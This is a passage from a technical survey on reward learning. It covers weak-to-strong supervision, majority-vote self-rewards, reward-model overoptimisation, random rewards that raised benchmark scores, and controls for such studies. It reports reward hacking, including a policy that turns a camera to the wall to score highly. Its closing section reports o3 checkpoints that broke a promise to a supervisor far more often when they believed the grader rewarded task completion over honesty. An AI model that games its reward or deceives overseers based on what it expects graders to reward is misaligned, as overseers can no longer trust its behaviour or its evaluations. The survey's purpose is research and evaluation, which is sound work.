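Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. In reward modelling, on the comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size.

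One remedy was generative fine-tuning. Before using any weak labels, the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparison data, including the bad responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling that also included this fine-tuning. Stopping training at the best moment brought the share to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which are unavailable in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

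Researchers have since applied the idea to reasoning, mathematics and preference training. Reward modelling looks easier when the models are closer in size. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion. On the dataset they had trained on, the students came within about one point of the ceiling on average. The recovered share becomes erratic when the supervisor scores close to the ceiling. In one case, the supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling was 71.31% and the student scored 71.50%, so the recovered share was 173% for a gain of less than half a point.

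### When the student copies its teacher's errors

The training loss does not favor correct predictions from the student where the supervisor's labels are wrong. Whether the student corrects an error depends on how easily it can learn the pattern behind that error.

Suppose a small model compares pairs of poems about goldfish and picks the better one 60% of the time. If its errors are random, no rule predicts its labels on new pairs better than true quality does, so a student with enough data learns true quality and can far exceed its supervisor. But suppose the small model always picks the longer poem, and the longer poem is better 60% of the time. Length then predicts every label and true quality predicts only 60% of them, so the student gets the lowest loss by copying the supervisor.

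Real supervisors fall between these cases. If a supervisor labels 60 of 100 pairs correctly, a student that agrees with 54 of those labels and 24 of the 40 wrong ones is right on 54 + 16 = 70 pairs. The student is more accurate than the supervisor, even though it copies most of the supervisor's errors. The two models agree on 78 pairs, whereas an 80% accurate student whose errors were unrelated to the supervisor's would agree on 56. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is a sign of copying.

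With more training, a student copies more of its supervisor's errors. A student with unlimited weak labels and the capacity to fit them would match its supervisor exactly, so the recovered share of the performance gap would be zero. In the reward modelling experiments with the largest size differences between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data.

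Other results support the hopeful view. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. In experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Training on weak labels also improved the student's internal features more than its own predictions showed. On a sample of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on the large model's activations with correct labels was 72% accurate before the model was trained on weak labels and 78% accurate afterwards. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

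A student tends to correct errors that come from the supervisor's lack of capacity, because a larger model has no ready way to represent them. When the weak supervisor is a person, the student may correct fewer errors. Language models learn from human text and may represent common human mistakes very well, which would make those mistakes easy to copy. Burns and colleagues give this as a reason their results may be too optimistic.

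They also tried a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own confident predictions, much like the pseudo-labels described earlier. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This improvement has not carried over well to reward models. In experiments by Le and colleagues, the confidence loss left students slightly further from the ceiling on their own dataset and barely closer on others.

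### Testing students on other preference datasets

Most experiments test the student on the same kind of data that the supervisor labelled. Le and colleagues tested whether the student keeps its advantage on a different dataset. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Datasets on the same subject still differ a great deal. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People labelled both, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

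For each dataset, the supervisor trained on half of the correct labels and relabelled the other half for the student. The student then faced the other two datasets on the same subject without any training on them, which is called a zero-shot test. These are the percentages of pairs that Llama models ranked correctly after training on HelpSteer3, averaged over three runs:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
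|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Ceiling (correct HelpSteer3 labels) | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student looks competent on HelpSteer3 but is little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, a weakness that an engineer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would miss.

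Weak labels cause only part of this failure. The same large model scores 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on that dataset's correct labels, 18.2 points more than the student. Training it on correct HelpSteer3 labels instead lowers the score by 11.7 points, which is the effect of changing the dataset. The weak labels account for the other 6.6 points. Averaged over all 24 combinations of models and datasets, changing the dataset lowers the score by 5.2 points, and weak labels lower it by only 1.2 more.

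The paper's title also suggests a sharper contrast than its results show. Averaged over all its experiments, the ordinary student beat its supervisor by about 1.2 points on the training dataset and by about 2.4 points on the others. The student's advantage usually transferred, but the absolute accuracy of every model transferred badly, including those trained on correct labels.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal features towards quirks of one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

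$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{d}\,\overline{\lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the ordinary loss on the supervisor's labels, $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the last-layer activations of the student and the frozen copy, and $d$ is their length. The bar denotes an average over the tokens of a response, and the penalty adds the averages for both responses in a pair. Training takes about 14% longer.

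ANCHOR raised the student's average advantage over the supervisor from 1.2 to 2.3 points on the training dataset and from 2.4 to 3.4 on the others. It reduced the average loss that weak labels caused on other datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23. Simpler ways of limiting how far the student moves also helped. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, penalising changes in the model's parameters beat ANCHOR by 1.1 points on UltraFeedback but was 4.0 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. Of the three penalty strengths tested, the weakest worked best, so an even weaker one might do better.

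Methods of this kind cannot supply preferences that the training dataset lacks. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. The same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, also below the supervisor. Only training data closer to Anthropic Helpful could be expected to fix that. The experiments measured accuracy on fixed pairs and, in one test, the choice of the best of four responses, but did not train a policy on any of these rewards.

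### A theory of feature elicitation

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study mathematically how weak labels could bring out knowledge from pretraining. They represent a prompt and response as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the true reward as a sum over tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_k r_k(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

The direction $\theta_k$ gives the combination of inputs that matters for task $k$. Pretraining has narrowed this direction down to a small $s$-dimensional subspace but has not identified it. In the simulation, $d$ is 1,024 and $s$ is 128. The supervisor is a small network that has nearly learned the direction for one target task. The student generates its own examples, almost all of them within the target subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores.

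Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the target direction with on the order of $s^{3/2}$ examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on random inputs needs on the order of $d^2 s$ in the simulated case. Ignoring constants, these come to about 1,450 and 130 million examples. In the simulation, the neurons for the target task that started close enough to its direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning had not reached that alignment after 20 million steps.

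The theory also predicts that the student keeps its features for other tasks, provided the network devotes enough neurons to them relative to their weight in the reward. Under ordinary fine-tuning, neurons for a related task turn towards the target direction and lose their original one. The theory further predicts that concentrating the student's examples on the target task makes learning more accurate, consistent with the earlier result on generative fine-tuning. However, this may disturb features for other tasks.

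The supervisor's own error limits the student's guaranteed accuracy on the target direction, so these results do not show that the student corrects its supervisor. The student surpasses the supervisor only in that it also keeps its other abilities. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also changes the inputs, and most of the saving comes from that change. The argument would also allow an engineer to use correct labels on the same well-chosen inputs.

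The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network. Awano and Suzuki note that fitting the second layer to the supervisor's scores would drive the weights for other tasks to zero, so the features for those tasks would remain but would no longer affect the reward. In Le and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on weak labels moved the student's representation further from the pretrained one than ANCHOR did. Useful features in real language models may therefore need explicit protection.

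### Selecting reliable labels for reasoning steps

If some weak labels are better than others, an engineer can try to keep the good ones. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument instead of only its final answer. The questions are about biology, for example whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. The correct final answers are known, but expert labels for the steps would be very expensive.

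A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and automatic labellers judged each step. Some labels came from a larger language model that judged the step under three prompts. The others came from smaller models that continued the reasoning from that step several times, counting the step as correct if enough continuations reached the known answer. A majority vote combined the labels. The supervision is "weak" because the labels are unreliable, even though the main judge has eight times as many parameters as the student.

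DC-W2S then rates each label in two ways. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of the labellers' votes, so six votes to none gives 1 and three votes each gives 0.75. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Splitting both scores into high and low gives four groups:

| Group | Labellers agree on this step | Labellers agree on similar steps |
|---|---|---|
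| P1 | Yes | Yes |
| P2 | Yes | No |
| P3 | No | Yes |
| P4 | No | No |

The method chooses chains so that the four groups are about equally common, and it can also exclude particular groups from the loss. Chan and colleagues tested the reward model by having it pick the best of eight answers about a type of cell that was not in its training data. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 64.5% with 100,000 selected chains and 64.0% with all 351,000. Training on only the P1 labels, which were about 62% of the step labels, gave an F1 score of roughly 64%. Training on the P3 labels alone worked poorly, but adding them to the P1 labels helped.

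The evidence that selecting data reduces the amount needed is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. When another model wrote the answers, the full dataset gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for two selected sets.

The supporting theorem assumes that the consensus scores are calibrated, meaning that labels rated 90% reliable are correct 90% of the time. Agreement between labellers is evidence of this reliability only if they make different mistakes. Five independent labellers that are each 70% accurate agree unanimously on 17% of steps, and those labels are 98.6% correct. If the five made identical mistakes, they would agree on every step, but their labels would still be only 70% correct. Here one model supplied three of the votes, and the others came from the same family of models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading AI judges were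 equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### When the model is its own supervisor

A model can also label its own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 responses to a question and treat the most common answer as correct. Responses with that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. They then train the model on these rewards with GRPO, using the test questions but not their answers. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, from 4.6% to 10.0%.

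At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because a wrong answer earns the correct reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. Suppose 6 of 64 responses share a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 56 are scattered over different wrong answers. The popular wrong answer becomes the label. The 6 responses wrongly earn 1 and the 2 correct ones wrongly earn 0, but the other 56 rewards are right, which is 87.5%. If the problems with wrong labels all look like this, the total is

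$$0.37 \times 100\% + 0.63 \times 87.5\% \approx 92\%$$

Wrong labels produce fewer wrong rewards when the model's answers are scattered. Zuo and colleagues report that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which uses majority votes for in-context learning, reports 16.6% correct labels and 71.7% correct rewards on the same benchmark. By the same calculation, about a third of its rewards were wrong on problems with wrong labels, so its errors were less scattered.

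Reward accuracy can overstate how useful the rewards are for training, however. In the example, both correct responses are marked wrong and 10% of the wrong ones are marked correct, so J is −0.10 and training pushes the policy away from the right answer. Giving every response a reward of 0 would be 97% accurate, but the policy would learn nothing from it. The useful signal comes from problems where the majority answer is right, for which J is 1.

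Those problems can still help with the rest. On another competition benchmark, a trained model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score of its initial majority votes, so the majority answers must have improved during training, presumably because better reasoning carried over between problems.

### Why long runs collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewards of this kind sharpen whatever the model already prefers. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one fully optimised round with KL coefficient $\beta$ changes it to

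$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the correct answer starts at 35%, it falls to 4% over the same rounds.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes. That was nearly true when He and colleagues trained a small model on each of 25 problems separately, using the model's confidence as the reward. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. But learning carried over between problems. Training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two others.

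On a training set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as rewards from the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Tuning the settings changed when this happened but rarely prevented it, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. One likely reason is that once all responses agree on the easier problems, GRPO's remaining updates come from problems where responses still disagree, and the majority is more often wrong on those.

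Other self-generated rewards fail differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token favours repetition. Training on small datasets is safer, and He et al. found that it avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. The most promising use of self-generated rewards is therefore brief training on a particular set of questions.

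*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear from a model's responses, a loss that average accuracy can hide. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. The paper proposes tracking the leading answer's share and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can indicate that the model is settling on an answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

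### How a little outside checking helps

A vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reducing many responses to one winner ignores how the rest were distributed, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Using the whole distribution keeps that information, but correcting an error that most responses share still requires evidence from outside the model.

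*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check responses before the vote. Suppose that of 20 responses, 4 are correct, 6 share one wrong answer and 10 each have a different wrong answer. The tool approves 3 correct responses, 1 with the shared wrong answer and 5 with other wrong answers. If each approved response counts as three votes, the correct answer beats the shared wrong answer by 10 to 8, even though only a third of the approvals are right. This works because the mistaken approvals are spread over many answers.

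Gupta and Joshi report that a tool with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every response the tool rejected made results worse. They also describe a stricter check that required a formal proof of the majority answer. It did about as well as training on the true answers, averaging 35.40 over nine benchmarks for one model, compared with 35.56 for the true answers.

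When no tool can check the answers, an engineer can buy correct labels for some of the problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

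## Telling real robustness from apparent robustness

Most studies of robustness report measures that are easier to obtain than true reward, such as the reward model's accuracy or the policy's score on a public benchmark. These measures can mislead because a policy can be useless even when its reward model is accurate, and a worthless reward can seem to produce a good policy.

### A reward model that is right 99% of the time

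Suppose the table-cleaning robot's owner has 1,000 clips. In 200 of them the robot clears the whole table, which is worth 8 points. In 790 it clears part of the table, which is worth less, and in 10 it turns the camera to the wall, which is worth nothing. A reward model scores all the table-clearing clips correctly but gives each camera clip 10 points. It is right on 99% of the clips, and its average error is 0.1 points. A policy that maximises this reward turns the camera to the wall every time. It earns 0 points, while the best policy earns 8, so its regret is 8 points, the maximum possible.

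Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that low training error does not guarantee low regret, a problem they call error-regret mismatch. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar earlier theoretical result that a few corrupted states can cause nearly the worst possible regret.

Low error is enough under a condition on coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average absolute error on its data, and let $C_\pi$ be the largest importance weight for a policy $\pi$, meaning the most by which $\pi$ makes any behaviour more common than it is in the data. The predicted and true average rewards of $\pi$ then differ by at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high on the learned reward as the best policy $\pi^*$ does, so its regret can only come from these two differences:

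$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon$$

A policy that always clears the whole table does so 5 times as often as in the data, and one that always turns the camera does so 100 times as often. The bound is 105 × 0.1 = 10.5, which is uninformative because the largest possible regret is 8. If training can't make any behaviour more than 5 times as common as in the data, the bound falls to 10 × 0.1 = 1. The highest-scoring policy then turns the camera 5% of the time and clears the table the other 95%, so its actual regret is 0.4.

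The data must therefore cover both the best policy and the policy that training will produce, and nobody knows the latter in advance. A KL penalty helps only partly, because it limits the average log importance weight but not the largest weight.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To observe the mismatch during training, researchers need a true reward that they can compute. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed gold reward model in place of human annotators, as the experiments on importance-weighted retraining later did. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula described the gold score under reinforcement learning:

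$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the sizes of the reward model and its dataset. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, it peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, and is back to zero when the divergence is about 148. By this formula, a policy has always lost everything it gained when its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

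Larger policies started better and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in that setup it was no better than stopping earlier.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect. An engineer therefore can't use the 2022 results to calculate how far a policy can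 safely move for a given number of labels.

### What reward model benchmarks predict

Few engineers have a gold reward model for their own task, so many choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

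They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 responses per prompt, benchmark scores correlated with performance on other tasks at 0.87. They then trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones.

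Coverage probably explains part of the difference. Picking the best of 16 responses can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, while PPO has no such limit. *RewardBench 2* also reports the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any decline later in training. An engineer couldn't identify that checkpoint without a trusted evaluation.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built from a different base model than the policy, barely improved the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and data, instead of using the published model directly.

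A reward model can also rank outputs correctly but score them too close together. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad goldfish poem equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but the resulting policy gradient is a hundredth of the gradient from scores of 1 and 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that low reward variance on the policy's own outputs makes training slow, so a less accurate reward model can be the better teacher. A reward model may separate one policy's outputs well and another's badly, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove a difference that is only in scale.

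Earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was related to the policy's regret, more closely for best-of-N than for PPO, but that regret varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers better content when the worse response has the more attractive style. Reward models that did well on this test produced policies with less bias towards length and formatting. A benchmark aimed at one known flaw may predict that flaw in the policy better than a general score predicts overall quality.

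Gupta and Joshi describe a similarly coarse relationship for verifiers. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

The opposite error is to credit a reward for an improvement it did not cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 benchmark.

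| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, on problems where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A random reward has a J of zero, so the average update before clipping should be zero. At that value, accuracy barely changed in Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, but here the random reward gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with the uninformative rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains were smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. There the weaker rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly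 better.

#### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.72, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that random rewards therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code and inventing its output, since it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which helps explain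 why random rewards don't improve every model.

In their experiments, training without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain. The 2026 revision of the paper keeps this explanation, but another group's results contradict it.

#### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed many truncated MATH-500 problems, as described earlier, and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each. On a benchmark released later, it completed none and answered 2% correctly.

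They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy on these problems, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that the official chat template considerably lowered the untrained model's MATH-500 score, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the template.

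In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5. They traced the retrieval of stored answers to layers 18 to 20 and found that later layers adapted the result. After training with spurious rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the prompts, which would be surprising if it had learned to reason better about the problems.

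#### Stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too rare to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the clipped part. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from a stronger model's outputs, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

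One proposed explanation for why strong models improve when trained on random rewards is that these rewards do less damage to them. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct ones a total advantage of 4 (before dividing by the standard deviation), and random rewards lose all of it on average. If 12 are correct, the total is only 3, so the loss is smaller. But the whole advantage is still lost, so the average push towards correct responses is zero in both cases. The calculation therefore explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

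The Llama result is also weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that the model's base and its teacher both showed contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's failure shows only that contamination is not sufficient.

#### Abilities that training can reach

A more recent account considers what the model could learn to do with a little training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, then tested them on synthetic mathematics problems. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written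 them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7.

The responses and rewards were the same, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Contamination with the test problems can't fully explain gains on synthetic problems. In another experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. One later checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt asked it to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without that instruction.

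These best-run results overstate the effect of random rewards. In the first experiment, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the 16 runs in that group gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking the best run by its test score uses information about the right answers, which random rewards do not contain.

The four accounts overlap, and the experiments differ in models, prompts and problems. Memorisation and a poor starting prompt probably explain much of the MATH-500 result for Qwen2.5-Math, while Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can also bring out abilities on new problems. The reward did not teach the model which answers were correct in any of these cases. A method that raises the same model's MATH-500 score by 25 points therefore beats random rewards by less than 4 points.

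### Wrong rewards in offline learning

A similar confusion can arise in robotics. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true reward in fixed datasets with zeros, random numbers or its exact negative. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some agents trained on wrong rewards did better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

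This happens because offline algorithms are pessimistic. They assume that actions outside the data have bad consequences, which gives the agent an incentive to stay where it has data. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing from after a fall, and the agent has to stay upright to stay within the data.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a return of −100, the worst possible, to anything outside the data. A good hop earns 0.5 per step under the true reward, but the reward is negated, so the agent receives −0.5. Hopping forever is worth −50. Falling after ten steps is worth −95.2, with −4.8 from the hops and −90.4 from what follows, which is outside the data. The agent therefore keeps hopping even though the negated reward penalises every hop.

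This works only if staying within the data leads to good behaviour, a condition Li, Misra and colleagues call positive data bias. All HalfCheetah episodes have the same length, so survival doesn't indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies in the data. Such agents also did worse when the data came from a varied mixture of policies, because there were many ways to survive and only some were good. More diverse data can therefore make an agent more dependent on an accurate reward.

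The theory assumes that the data cover the best policy. It also requires the data to cover the trained policy, and pessimism meets this requirement by keeping that policy close to the data. This bias toward the data can also be harmful, because if a dataset contains only bad ways of doing a task, even the true reward won't produce a good policy.

Li, Misra and colleagues suggest measuring the bias by training with all three wrong rewards and taking the lowest true score. If the best possible score is 100 and the lowest of the three is 80, a new reward-learning method can improve on the lowest score by at most 20 points on that dataset. The same bias may partly explain the success of zero rewards on Hopper in the earlier experiments with unlabelled data.

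### The controls a study needs

An experiment on reward learning should therefore include a run with random rewards and, for offline learning, runs with zero and negated rewards. The useful result is how much better the learned reward performs than these alternatives. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points over the untrained model, but this was 7.7 points more than the gain from random rewards. Each condition needs several runs because random rewards can raise or lower accuracy by chance.

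The comparison with the untrained model also needs to be fair. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model when the latter is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which is easy to try. The 15-point gain from the Python prompt shows how large the effect of prompting can be.

Testing a method on several model families shows whether it depends on the particular behavior of one model. Using two sizes of Qwen is a weak test, since they share much of their training data. Shao and colleagues applied TTRL, the majority-vote method from the previous section, to model families other than Qwen and often found no gain.

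Test problems should be newer than the model or generated for the study. If that isn't possible, Wu and colleagues' truncated problems are an easy way to check for memorisation. The random-reward run is still needed with fresh problems, because Mao and colleagues found gains on synthetic problems too.

None of these controls detects a policy that has learned to exploit its reward. Detecting that requires measuring the reward's errors on the policy's own outputs before and after training. Suppose a verifier passes 300 of 1,000 responses at the start and 900 of 1,000 at the end. A trusted check of 100 passed responses at each stage finds 10 errors at the start and 40 at the end. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, true accuracy has risen from about 27% to 54%, while the pass rate has risen from 30% to 90%. Applying the starting error rate to the 900 final passes would overestimate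 final accuracy at 81%.

A verifier's error rate can vary widely with the model it checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones, though this was outside reinforcement learning. In another study they review, a policy trained on a reward model for reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so much of that gain came from wording. Their reporting protocol includes error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, a trusted reward recorded alongside the training reward, and results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. The last two items would have revealed the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

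### Policies that learn to please the grader

Even a reward with no errors on the training tasks does not determine what the policy has learned. A model that does what its users want behaves identically to one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward, as long as that prediction matches what users want, so correct labels reinforce both equally.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated real from apparent robustness by changing what a model believes. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The models then faced a programming task they could finish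 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late model could look very honest or very dishonest depending on its beliefs about the grader, and a test in which the grader rewards honesty would show only the 9% rate.
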